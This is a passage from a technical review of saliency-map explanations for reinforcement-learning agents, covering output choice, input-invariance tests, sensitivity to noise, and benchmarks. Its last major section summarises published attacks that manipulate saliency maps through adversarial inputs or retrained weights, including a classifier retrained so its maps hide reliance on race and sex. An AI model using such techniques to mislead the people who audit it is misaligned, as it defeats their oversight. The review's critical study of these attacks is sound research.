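The bracket is the chosen action's logit gradient minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients, so anything common to every logit cancels. The drawback is that probabilities saturate. With two actions, the gradient of the probability is $y(1-y)$ times the gradient of the logit difference. That factor is 0.25 when the actions are equally likely and about 0.007 when one logit exceeds the other by 5, so the map nearly vanishes on the frames where the agent is most certain. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities but make an exception for methods that have vanishing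 gradients.

The logit difference has neither problem, which makes it a good default for softmax policies. With more than two actions, the researcher has to decide what to subtract from the chosen action's logit. One option is the logit of the second-best action, which shows what separates the top two actions. Another is the average of all the logits, which shows what separates the chosen action from the whole set.

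Saliency maps for **Q-networks** have to be interpreted differently, because the outputs estimate return. If the numbers for A and B were Q-values, B would predict a return $5x_2$ higher than A would for both actions, and observed rewards could show that prediction to be wrong. The difference between the two maps would then reflect a real difference in the value estimates, even though both networks always pick the same greedy action.

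A saliency map of one Q-value mixes the value of the state with the advantage of the action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a family of methods that mask whole objects and compare Q-values to judge each object's effect on the choice of action. An object like the white queen in the SARFA chess example could score highly under these methods without affecting the choice. Huber and colleagues estimate the advantage by subtracting the mean Q-value over actions. In both networks, this gives $(x_1 - x_2)/2$ for "left" and the same gradient, (0.5, −0.5).

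### The constant-shift test

Another way for one function to receive two maps is through the coding of its input. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a copy for pixels from −1 to 0 and adjusted the biases of its first layer to cancel the shift. If $m$ is the shift and $w$ and $b_1$ are a neuron's weights and bias, the new bias is

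$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{T}m$$

Every neuron then has the same activation as before, so the two networks give identical outputs for corresponding images. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should also produce identical maps for the two networks, a requirement they call input invariance.

Multiplying the gradient by the input can fail as a saliency method because a constant shift in the input can change the scores even when the output stays the same. For example, the neuron $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ outputs 2 for a white pixel $x_1 = 1$ and a black pixel $x_2 = 0$, and the method gives these pixels scores of 2 and 0. Subtracting 1 from both pixels and adding a bias of 3 keeps the output at 2, but the scores become 0 and −1, so the saliency moves from the white pixel to the black one.

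Plain gradients pass the test because the shift doesn't affect them. Gradient times input fails, as does layer-wise relevance propagation with a zero reference. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a straight path from a reference image to the actual one, fails with an all-zero reference but passes with a black one, because the pixel values that represent black shift with the encoding. Kindermans and colleagues made it fail with the black reference too by adding a checkered pattern to every image instead of a uniform shift. Of the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from the covariance of the data, passed every version of the test.

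The failures make more sense given that zero is black in the original coding and white in the shifted coding. Gradient times input roughly measures contributions relative to an all-zero image, so the two maps compare the digit with different backgrounds. Both maps may be legitimate. The problem is that the reference changes without anyone choosing it, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* accordingly treats the reference as one more setting of the method. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data before computing the map would make many of the methods robust to these particular shifts, though not to every possible transformation.

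Two teams that scale Atari frames differently could therefore get different relevance maps from equivalent networks. Under gradient times input, a black background gets no relevance if black is coded as 0, but may get a lot if black is coded as −1. A method can pass the test and still have the logit problem. The gradient of a single logit is unaffected by input coding, but it still gave policies A and B different maps.

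### How settings affect maps of Atari agents

Huber and colleagues tested these choices on agents. They trained one deep Q-network on each of four games (Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout) and compared five methods: occlusion with black patches, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME.

Their main test starts from a completely corrupted frame and restores its pixels 84 at a time, beginning with the most salient. If the most salient pixels are the ones that matter, the output should rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. They ran four versions, corrupting the frame with either black or random pixels and recording either the Q-value or the advantage.

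Before the comparison, they tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten varied frames per setting and kept the best that took no more than about three seconds per map. For the blur method, the combined score, where higher is better, changed irregularly with the radius: it was 3.08 for 2 pixels, −0.84 for 5, −3.94 for 7 and 0.68 for 9. Someone who tried only a few values by hand could easily choose a poor one.

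The final comparison used 1,000 frames from each game. For Pac-Man, the average areas included:

| Method | Q-value, black test | Q-value, random test | Advantage, black test | Advantage, random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
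| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

When only the patch changes from black to grey, occlusion goes from the best method for the Q-value to worse than a random map under the black test, and the reverse happens under the random test. This is partly circular, because a map made by blacking out objects has an advantage in a test that also blacks them out. But it also shows that what "matters" to the agent depends on what replaces the missing pixels. In Pac-Man, black makes an object disappear into the background, while a grey square adds something the agent has probably never encountered. Researchers adopted blurring partly to avoid choosing a colour, but it has the same problem, since it also did better under the random test than under the black one.

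The results also depended on the target output. Occlusion was generally strongest for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, provided that the fill suited the test. None of the SARFA maps that the team inspected for Pac-Man highlighted the score display, whereas the other methods' maps often did. The score is a good indicator of the state's value, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move. In a separate check with randomised weights, the blur method's maps depended little on the output layer until the team replaced the method's sum over all actions with the chosen action's Q-value.

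No method did well in every version and every game. LIME led most of the tests on Breakout, but in Frostbite and Space Invaders a random map had the highest advantage score under the random test in the main comparison. The margins were tiny. In Frostbite, the random map scored 0.40 against 0.38, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 across the 1,000 frames. These standard deviations measure variation between frames, so they don't measure how much a RISE or LIME map would change if someone reran the method on the same frame.

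Huber and colleagues recommend first deciding whether the question is about the value or the action and what should replace a missing object, then tuning the method for that question. Few agent studies have measured their maps this carefully. In a 2025 review, Beylier and colleagues still describe agent saliency as mainly an exploratory tool that lacks systematic, quantitative analysis. The benchmark has only one agent per game, so it cannot establish whether the best settings for one training seed are also best for another.

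## How small changes in the observation alter the map

Small, non-adversarial changes to the observation can alter a saliency map even when the agent's weights and the saliency method's settings stay fixed. Examples include camera noise, a slight increase in screen brightness, a one-pixel shift of the image, and the step to the game's next frame.

### The first-order account

A gradient map changes when the output has a different slope at the altered frame. For a small change $\delta$ in the input,

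$$\nabla f(x+\delta) \approx \nabla f(x) + H\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

Each entry $H_{ij}$ of the matrix $H$, called the Hessian, is the rate at which the derivative for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ gets brighter. Take $f = x_1x_2$, whose gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$. Raising $x_1$ from 0.50 to 0.52 while $x_2$ stays at 0.50 changes the gradient from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.52), so the score rises only for the pixel that didn't change. In the same way, moving the paddle in Pong could alter the saliency of a ball that hasn't changed.

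Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, use this approximation to explain why the maps of image classifiers change so easily. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient map is the same for every input. Their simplest vulnerable model applies a curved function $g$ to a weighted sum, $f = g(w^{T}x)$. The relative change in a pixel's score is then

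$$\frac{g''(w^{T}x)}{g'(w^{T}x)}\;w^{T}\delta$$

This expression is the same for every pixel, so the whole map gets stronger or weaker without changing its pattern, and normalisation would remove the difference. The pattern can change only if the network has at least two curved units with different weights.

Accidental noise also changes the map much less than a perturbation optimised to change it, because the noise's contributions to $w^{T}\delta$ mostly cancel. Suppose the 7,056 pixels of an 84 × 84 frame have weights of equal size and $w$ has length 1. Random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ typically shift the weighted sum by about $\epsilon$. If every change moved the sum in the same direction, the shift would be $84\epsilon$.

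### Jumps in ReLU networks

The Hessian of a logit or Q-value from a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere. To first order, a small enough change in the frame therefore leaves the gradient map unchanged, and this holds until a unit switches on or off.

Within a region of inputs that activate the same units, the network is a linear function of its input. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (*Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) write this as $f(x) = W_r x + b_r$ for every $x$ in region $r$. The gradient map is $W_r$ throughout the region and changes abruptly at the border.

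A slight change in brightness can move an observation across the border between a unit's active and inactive regions. The unit $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$ outputs 0.01 at (0.51, 0.50), where its gradient is (1, 1). Dimming both pixels by 2% brings their sum below 1, and the gradient becomes (0, 0). The bias stays fixed here, whereas in the constant-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues it is adjusted to cancel the change in input.

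Cohan and colleagues measured how often agents cross these borders during play. They trained agents on four simulated locomotion tasks, with 18 policy network sizes and five seeds for each. They then drew straight lines between successive states and counted the borders those lines crossed. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot and the task they report in most detail, the number of crossings along fixed trajectories from the final policy rose by about 50% during training. But the crossings per unit of distance along each policy's own current trajectories fell, because those trajectories grew longer.

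These networks had only 32 to 192 hidden units in the policy, and the density of borders was roughly proportional to the number of units. The convolutional design that Wang and colleagues used on Atari has about 22,000 units for an 84 × 84 input. If the same proportion held, a path of the same length would cross more than 100 times as many borders, although extrapolating from joint angles to pixels is unreliable. Each crossing would probably also matter less, since one unit among thousands contributes little to the gradient. Many small jumps in the gradient can together resemble smooth curvature, which may be why the Hessian remains a useful guide for ReLU networks. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation to compute second derivatives, and the perturbations they found this way also changed the original network's maps.

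### A complete reversal with no change in output

The gradient of $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ changes only where the two inputs are equal. Moving from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51) crosses that line, which leaves the output at 0.51 but changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

Occlusion shows the same reversal. Setting $x_1$ to zero at the first point lowers the output from 0.51 to 0.50, and setting $x_2$ to zero leaves it unchanged, so the scores are (0.01, 0). At the second point they are (0, 0.01). These scores are tiny compared with the output, but scaling each map to a maximum of 1, as software often does before drawing a heatmap, turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1).

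| Method, with zero as the baseline where needed | Map at (0.51, 0.50) | Map at (0.50, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Occlusion | 0.01, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Occlusion, scaled to a maximum of 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51, 0 | 0, 0.51 |
| SHAP, computed exactly | 0.26, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.26 |

Averaging over a path does not make integrated gradients more stable here, because the straight path from (0, 0) to (0.51, 0.50) never crosses the border. SHAP barely changes, because it also includes what each pixel adds when the other is absent. Adding $x_1$ raises the output by 0.51 when $x_2$ is zero and by 0.01 when $x_2$ is 0.50, so the SHAP value of $x_1$ is the average, 0.26.

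Whether the gradient method has failed here depends on what the map is for. Ghorbani and colleagues say it hasn't. They attribute the change to the network, because a gradient map measures sensitivity at one input and the sensitivity really is different at the other. This is plainly true of the max function, since at (0.51, 0.50) a very small change in $x_2$ has no effect on the output.

But people rarely use a saliency map to learn about infinitesimal changes. It would be wrong to read (1, 0) as meaning that the function does not depend on $x_2$, because raising $x_2$ by only 0.02 makes it the larger input and changes the output. The gradient map and the scaled occlusion map both fail to show what the output depends on over a realistic range of frames. The unscaled occlusion scores are at least small enough to show that removing either pixel alone hardly changes the output.

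Kiourti and colleagues object that researchers who test explanations with slightly altered inputs often mistake the network's fragility for a fault in the explanation method. They added uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to copies of an image, and the classifier mislabelled about half of them. With noise of up to 0.06, it mislabelled 85%. An explanation should change if the network gives a different answer. Their requirement that the output stay similar rules out such cases, but it does not rule out the reversal in the max function, because the output there is identical at the two points.

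### Near-tied actions

When a Q-learning agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value, a map of that action's Q-value is a map of the maximum over all actions. If the Q-values are $15 + x_1$ for "up" and $15 + x_2$ for "down", the gradient map reverses exactly as in the example above. But the map for "up" is (1, 0) on both frames, and the map for the difference between the two Q-values is (1, −1) on both. The gradient map reverses only because the output being mapped changes when the agent's choice changes.

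Near ties between Q-values are common in some games. In Seaquest, the average gap was only 0.04, so a relative shift of less than 0.3% between two Q-values could change the chosen action. Wang and colleagues warn that small amounts of noise in the training updates can reorder the actions and make the policy switch abruptly. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) also links unstable action selection to small gaps. Noise in a frame can reorder the actions in the same way.

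Such a switch may matter little to the agent. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) points out that if the gap is very small, the wrong action is nearly as good as the right one. The map can therefore reverse completely even when the choice of action has almost no consequences. Reporting the gap beside the map would make these cases easy to spot, as would keeping the explained action fixed when comparing the original and altered frames.

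Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, measured how far a state can change before the agent's action does. Starting from one state, they changed one variable by one step at a time and collected every state they could reach without the action changing. For a near-optimal agent in a small taxi game, this region contained 125 states when the agent was driving south towards its passenger, but only 3 when it was picking the passenger up. A small region can be appropriate, because picking someone up is only correct in one place. But in a simple grid world, they found a region of only 2 states for moving forward, and they describe that decision as brittle. The study measured actions, not saliency maps, but a saliency map for the chosen action explains a different output when the action changes.

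### Shifts and frame stacks

If the whole picture moves one pixel to the right, a good map should move with it, so the researcher should move the new map back one pixel before comparing it with the original. The maps will probably still differ. In the Atari network of Wang and colleagues, the filters in the first layer move four pixels at a time and those in the second layer move two positions at a time, so only shifts by multiples of eight pixels line up with both grids. After a one-pixel shift, the filters cover different parts of the ball, so different units may become active.

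Stacked frames add another complication because the network can infer speed from them. Suppose a ball is at horizontal positions 40, 42, 44 and 46 in four successive frames. Shifting all four frames by one pixel leaves its speed at 2 pixels per frame. Shifting only the last frame puts the ball at 47 and raises its apparent speed over the last step to 3. That shift is too small to notice on the screen, but it increases the apparent speed by half, so a large change in the map could be appropriate.

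The saliency map of a frame stack also has a separate layer for each frame, and these layers can differ. *The Game Imitation* (2017) examined a network that learned a fighting game by imitating play rather than by reinforcement learning. In one example, the saliency was mostly on one character, Pikachu, in the recent frames and mostly on another, Mario, in the older frames. The paper suggests that the older frames partly serve to convey velocity. Adding the layers together would hide this pattern, and showing only the newest layer would leave most of it out.

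When play advances by one step, every frame in the stack moves to an older position and the oldest drops out, so the same frame can get a different map because it is now the second-newest. New objects also appear. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019), which builds an attention layer into the agent and uses it as the map, shows two consecutive frames in which the agent detects a target entering from the left. In Breakout, by contrast, attention stayed on the end of a finished tunnel after the ball had moved elsewhere.

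### Measured input sensitivity

Direct measurements on agents are scarce. The clearest come from Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, a benchmark of explanation methods for reinforcement learning. They trained a deep Q-network on Breakout and another on Pong, stored 3,776 and 4,000 observations from play, and tested five methods. Their score, called relative input stability, is the largest relative change in the map divided by the relative change in the input:

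$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{E(x)-E(x')}{E(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The divisions inside the norms are pixel by pixel, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero in the denominator. Lower scores mean more stable maps.

| Method | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.375 | 0.044 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.109 | 0.758 |
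| SARFA | 0.653 | 2.291 |
| Blur occlusion | 0.649 | 3.570 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.659 | 5.490 |

DeepSHAP estimates SHAP scores by passing contributions backward through the network, and GradientSHAP combines SHAP with integrated gradients. Xiong and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP and integrated gradients are the most stable methods, and they attribute this partly to averaging gradients. However, the ranking of those two reverses between Pong and Breakout, and the other three methods are almost equally stable in Breakout but differ widely in Pong. The study used one agent per game and reported no error bars, so it is hard to know how much of this would hold for another training seed.

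GradientSHAP may have done poorly in Pong partly because it usually samples its baselines at random, which adds noise to its maps. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) tested a closely related method, Expected Gradients, with 50 random perturbations per input and found that it was also sometimes highly sensitive, though the tests used tabular data, not agents.

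The formula is a larger worry for Atari maps because it measures relative change. If a ball pixel's score falls from 0.80 to 0.40, its relative change is 0.5. If a background pixel's score rises from 0.001 to 0.003, its relative change is 2, so it counts four times as much, even though the difference would be invisible on a heatmap. A score of exactly zero makes the fraction undefined unless the software adds a correction. The results may therefore depend heavily on how each method treats pixels that hardly matter.

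Xiong and colleagues also tested four games in which the input is a list of numbers. In Cart Pole, which has four inputs, the scores ranged from 13.7 for integrated gradients to 54.7 for blur occlusion. In a basketball game with 520 inputs, all the scores were between 1.0 and 1.9, and SARFA did better than DeepSHAP. The scores are evidently not comparable across games, and the methods don't reliably rank in the same order either.

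The evidence on plain random noise comes from image classifiers. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered the brightness of each pixel in 512 photographs by 8 levels. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the maps came from gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, a method similar to layer-wise relevance propagation. But the noise mostly moved saliency between nearby pixels and hardly changed the overall shape of the maps. If the same is true of agents, each object's share of the saliency could be stable even when pixel overlap is poor. A ball only a few pixels wide would be the most likely exception.

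Most of these scores record the maximum change in the map, but for accidental noise the average change is often more useful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes both. If independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 were added to each input of the max function, the gradient map would reverse in about 36% of noisy copies at (0.51, 0.50) and in about one copy in 5,000 at (0.60, 0.50). A thorough enough search for the maximum would find a reversal at both points, so the maximum would not distinguish them.

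### Stored frames and live play

All of these map measurements use stored frames. The researcher alters a frame, computes the new map and discards the frame, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent would have done next. In live play, an altered frame can change the agent's action and therefore the frames that follow.

A noisy run can quickly diverge from a clean one. If noise independently changes the agent's action on 1% of steps, only about 37% of noisy runs will still match the clean run's actions after 100 steps. After the first different action, the two runs may show different screens, so comparing their saliency maps raises the same problem as comparing maps from two policies that each generate their own play. With stacked frames, a single corrupted frame also stays in the input for several steps.

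Saving the frames from the noisy run solves most of this problem. The researcher can then compute a map for each frame with and without the noise, which isolates the noise's direct effect on states the agent actually reached. But in tests on stored frames, shifting the ball in one frame of a stack may create a motion that the game could never produce. The hypothetical states of Elashkin and Grumberg may also be unreachable in play.

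Live tests are still needed to find out whether a visual change affects behaviour. Beylier and colleagues changed the colours of the bricks, the score display and the wall above in Breakout to see whether differences in saliency between four training algorithms went with differences in robustness. An agent could score lower in such a test because it misreads the new colours throughout, or because one early mistake leads it into unfamiliar states. Starting the clean and altered games from the same saved state, and comparing them at the first action that differs, would help separate these explanations.

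## Deliberate manipulation of saliency maps

An attacker can make a saliency map misleading by altering either the observation or the network's weights. Someone who controls a camera or video feed might alter the observations. A company that has to show its network to a regulator might alter the weights, as might a stranger who uploads a trained agent for others to download. A threat model specifies what the attacker can change, how much they know about the network, and what must stay the same to avoid detection.

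What an attack leaves unchanged matters most when judging it. If the map changes while the output stays fixed, the new map does not reflect a change in the decision it explains. Even a good explanation method might produce a new map if the agent's action changes too. The attacks below were all designed with white-box access, meaning the attacker can read the network's weights and compute gradients through it.

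### Changing the map but not the prediction

Ghorbani and colleagues used their test of random noise on image classifiers as a baseline for noise designed to change the map. They looked for the alteration $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\bigl(E(x),\,E(x+\delta)\bigr) \quad \text{with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \text{ and the same predicted class}$$

The limit means no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. They tried three versions of $D$, the measure of how much the map has changed. These rewarded lowering the saliency of the most salient pixels, moving the map's centre of mass, and increasing saliency in a chosen region, respectively.

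On 512 photographs, the first two versions reduced top-1000 overlap and rank correlation far more than random noise of the same size did. The predicted class never changed, and the network's confidence hardly changed. Moving the centre of mass made the most visible difference. When saliency was drawn into a region, the map for one correctly classified lorry highlighted the cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, and small images were harder than large ones, as the Hessian account predicts.

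A change to the input can alter the saliency map without altering the prediction. In a model with a single curved unit, $g(w^Tx)$, however, the same direction, $\text{sign}(w)$, has the largest effect on both. Ghorbani and colleagues show mathematically that the most effective directions for the map and the prediction can differ in a two-layer network. They then measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 small photographs and describe the directions as orthogonal.

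Each of these images consists of 3,072 numbers, and two unrelated directions in a space with that many dimensions nearly always meet at an angle within a few degrees of 90. The right angle found here therefore suggests only that the two weaknesses are unrelated. That is still enough for an attacker, because a small step at right angles to the direction in which the prediction changes fastest leaves the prediction almost unchanged.

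Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set themselves a harder task. They steered the map towards a target of their choice, and they held the network's whole output nearly constant, not only the predicted class. Their objective for the altered image $x'$ was to minimise

$$\|E(x') - m^{*}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

Here $m^{*}$ is the target map, $f$ is the network's output, and $\gamma$ (not the discount factor) sets the balance between the two aims. The method could give a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat. It even made one map spell out a message that it had been manipulated.

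They attacked six explanation methods, using 100 photographs for each. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. The six methods included layer-wise relevance propagation and PatternAttribution. PatternAttribution had been the only method to pass every constant-shift test by Kindermans and colleagues, so a method can evidently pass one stability test and fail another.

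### Why curvature makes this possible

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the result geometrically. All images that receive the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point. If the surface curves, moving along it changes the gradient's direction without changing the output.

The function $f = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ shows this in two dimensions, where each surface of equal output is a circle around the origin. The gradient is (1, 0) at (0.01, 0) and (0, 1) at (0, 0.01), a quarter of the way round the same circle. The saliency moves completely from one pixel to the other, although the two points are only 0.014 apart and the output is 0.01 at both. A step of the same length along the circle of radius 1 would turn the gradient by less than one degree, because that circle has one hundredth of the curvature.

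The general result is an upper limit on how far the map can move. If $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and $p$ and $q$ are two nearby inputs with the same output, then

$$\|n(p)-n(q)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q) \;\le\; \beta C\,d(p,q)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface nearby, $d(p,q)$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. The theorem applies to networks built from softplus units, which are smooth versions of ReLU units, and $\beta$ controls how sharply softplus bends. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound disappears, because the surface develops corners. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a corner wherever its two inputs are equal, so its gradient map can reverse over such a short distance.

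Strong curvature makes manipulation possible, but an upper limit doesn't guarantee that a small alteration will succeed. The proof covers only gradient maps, although the experiments suggest something similar holds for relevance propagation. Smoothing the explanation reduces the curvature, so it is an obvious defence to try.

An attack of this kind on an agent could be very hard to detect from gameplay. A game responds only to the agent's actions, so if none of the altered frames changes a deterministic policy's action, the gameplay and score stay the same. An agent with recurrent memory is harder to attack unnoticed, because an altered frame could affect later actions through the memory.

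Keeping the action fixed is still a weaker condition than the one Dombrowski and colleagues imposed. The same action could keep the highest Q-value even if that value changed greatly, and a change in the saliency map of that Q-value might then be justified.

### Changing the map and the action together

Huai and colleagues did not test that case. They describe their study as the first on attacks against explanations of reinforcement learning agents. Their input attack changes the agent's action and is designed to keep the saliency map from showing why.

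The attacker in their threat model cannot retrain the agent or alter its network, but can alter observations on their way from the game to the agent. Using full access to the network, the attacker prepares one pattern $\delta$ in advance and places it in the same region of many different frames:

$$\tilde{s} = (1-M)\odot s + M\odot\delta$$

The mask $M$ is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. The attacker wants to change the agent's action on every attacked frame while keeping the region's saliency low and the total reward about the same. Once the pattern exists, the attacker can use it without further access to the network.

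Huai and colleagues experimented on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, using deep Q-networks and A3C, an actor-critic algorithm. In the reward tests, the region was a 40 × 40 square in the top-left corner, about a quarter of the frame. When they attacked the 10% of frames on which the Q-values varied least between actions, the agents collected about as much reward as without the attack. Attacking the 10% with the most variation, where the choice of action matters more, reduced reward far more.

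They also derive a theoretical limit on the loss of reward and cite it as support for the attack's stealth. If the attacker alters every frame by at most $\epsilon$, the best achievable return changes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma R L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon$$

$\gamma$ is the discount factor, $R$ is the largest possible reward per step, and $L$ limits how quickly the next-state probabilities can change with the observation. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the expression equals $9{,}900\,RL\epsilon$. Returns always lie between $-100R$ and $100R$, so this limit rules anything out only if $L\epsilon$ is below about 0.02, and the reward curves are better evidence.

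The evidence that the attack misleads the map is much weaker, since it comes from a single Pong frame. When the attack used a 20 × 20 region in the top-left corner, the agent moved up when it should have moved down, and the Jacobian map highlighted other parts of the frame. Huai and colleagues don't report how often this happened or score the maps. The region covers only about 6% of the frame and may have had little saliency before the attack.

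The alteration was also fairly large. Its limit was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, about four times the 8 levels out of 255 that Ghorbani and colleagues used. Huai and colleagues say an attacker could use a much smaller value. Their formula also replaces the region's pixels instead of adding to them, so the actual change could exceed the limit wherever the original frame isn't black.

Changing the saliency map and the action together is different from changing the map alone. The map of the original frame explains "down" and the map of the altered frame explains "up", so the two would probably differ even if the explanation method worked perfectly. Computing both maps for the same action would remove this effect.

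A more serious problem would remain, because the map left out the altered region that caused the switch. A gradient map can omit such a region even when it is calculated correctly. Suppose that "down" has a logit of 0.5 and "up" has a logit of $\min(10p, 1)$, where $p$ is the brightness of the region. At $p = 0$ the agent moves down. At $p = 0.12$ the logit of "up" has reached its ceiling of 1, so the agent moves up, but the gradient with respect to $p$ is 0. The map correctly indicates that a slight change in brightness would make no difference, but it doesn't help explain why the action changed. Covering the region with black would lower the logit of "up" by 1, so an occlusion map with a black patch would find the region. Huai and colleagues tested only gradient-based maps, so their result may not apply to occlusion maps.

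### Attacks aimed only at the agent

An attack can alter an agent's saliency map even if the attacker isn't targeting the map. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a model of how their environment changes and use it to predict future outcomes. The attacker again had full access and could alter every pixel within a limit.

The attacks had five aims: to shift the policy's distribution over actions, to make that distribution more random, to lower the predicted value, to push the agent's internal state away from its normal course, and to make that state inconsistent with the learned model's predictions. They did much more damage than random noise. Across ten simulated control tasks, the R2-Dreamer agent scored 0.82 out of 1 under random noise and 0.42 under the attack on model consistency.

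Zhang and colleagues examined the maps in Reacher Easy, a task in which a jointed arm has to touch a target. They covered patches of the 20th frame of one episode and recorded how much the policy's mean action changed. They measured the target's object share and the distance from the map's centre of mass to the target. The attacked values are averages over the five attacks.

| Agent | Target's share, clean | Target's share, attacked | Change in distance to target |
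|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | 0.030 | 0.018 | +1.9 pixels |
| Dreamer | 0.034 | 0.021 | −1.0 pixels |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.035 | 0.025 | −1.3 pixels |
| Dreamer-Pro | 0.037 | 0.028 | +2.9 pixels |

The target's share of saliency fell in all four agents, by 24% to 40% of its original value. But this result comes from one frame of one task. The study also used random noise as a baseline for performance but not for the maps, so random noise of the same size might have lowered the share too.

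Zhang and colleagues suggest that different attacks disturb the maps in different ways. However, the target's share, averaged over the four agents, ranged only from 0.022 to 0.024 across attacks, which is too narrow to support much of a distinction on one frame. The maps' reported entropy was around 0.98, which appears to be a fraction of the maximum. If so, the saliency covered the frame almost evenly, and the target's share might mostly reflect its size.

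Larger changes in the map didn't correspond to greater damage to the agent either. R2-Dreamer lost the largest fraction of its target share but performed best under attack across the whole benchmark, while Dreamer-Pro lost the smallest fraction and performed worst. Zhang and colleagues treat the maps as complementary evidence and use performance as their main measure of robustness.

In Zhang and colleagues' timing experiments, attacks on the first half of an episode generally did more damage than attacks on the second half. They attribute this to errors persisting in the agent's memory, though an early error also has more time to do harm. If memory is the cause, an agent could produce an unusual map for an unaltered frame because its memory still contains the effects of earlier tampering.

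An attacker may not need full access to an agent to harm it. On Reacher Easy, alterations computed for one Dreamer agent also reduced the performance of the others. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether these alterations changed the other agents' saliency maps.

### Changing the weights

An attacker who can alter a network's weights can manipulate its saliency maps without changing the observations. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, give the example of a company whose income classifier relies on race and sex. Instead of removing the bias, a developer retrains the network so that its accuracy stays about the same while the saliency map gives those two features no importance. Heo et al. built such a network for census data.

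Most of their experiments used image classifiers. They continued training each network on its usual task and added a penalty that depended on its saliency maps. In one version, the penalty pushed saliency towards the border of the image regardless of what the image showed. They chose their own threshold for how close a map had to come to this target to count as a success, and tested 10,000 photographs not used in the retraining.

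| Network | Success with relevance propagation | Success with Grad-CAM | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 87.5% | 89.2% | 72.4% | 71.8%, 71.5% |
| ResNet50 | 83.2% | 97.3% | 76.1% | 73.0%, 74.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 26.6% | 81.8% | 74.4% | 72.5%, 73.7% |

Grad-CAM makes a coarse map by weighting the activity in a late layer according to its gradients. The relevance maps in the table also come from a late layer, and Heo and colleagues found such maps easier to manipulate than maps of individual pixels. Manipulation reduced accuracy by at most about three percentage points, and a buyer with no access to the original network would have no baseline against which to measure the drop.

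Swapping the maps of two classes was harder. Heo and colleagues tried to make the map for "elephant" highlight the fire engine, and vice versa, in composite pictures containing both. Using relevance propagation, they succeeded on about 95% of the pictures with VGG19, about a third with ResNet50 and none with DenseNet121.

Huai and colleagues applied a similar idea to agents. Their attacker has a trained deep Q-network but not its training data, so it collects substitute data by running the agent. It then continues the ordinary Q-learning updates with an added penalty on the saliency of the pixels that were originally most salient. The retrained agents earned about as much reward as the originals in all three games.

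To measure the effect on the map, they compared the top 706 of 7,056 pixels before and after the attack. In Pong, only about 10% of the original top pixels remained in the top 706, roughly the overlap expected between two random selections of that size.

This is stronger evidence than the single frame for the input attack because it averages over as many as 99 states. However, the ball and paddles could have kept much of their object share despite the low pixel overlap. Huai and colleagues also did not compare the retrained agent with one that received the same extra training without the penalty, so some of the change might have happened anyway. Similar reward does not show that the retrained agent behaves the same way, since it could choose different actions in many states and still score as well. Its maps would then reflect different decisions.

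### Detecting altered weights

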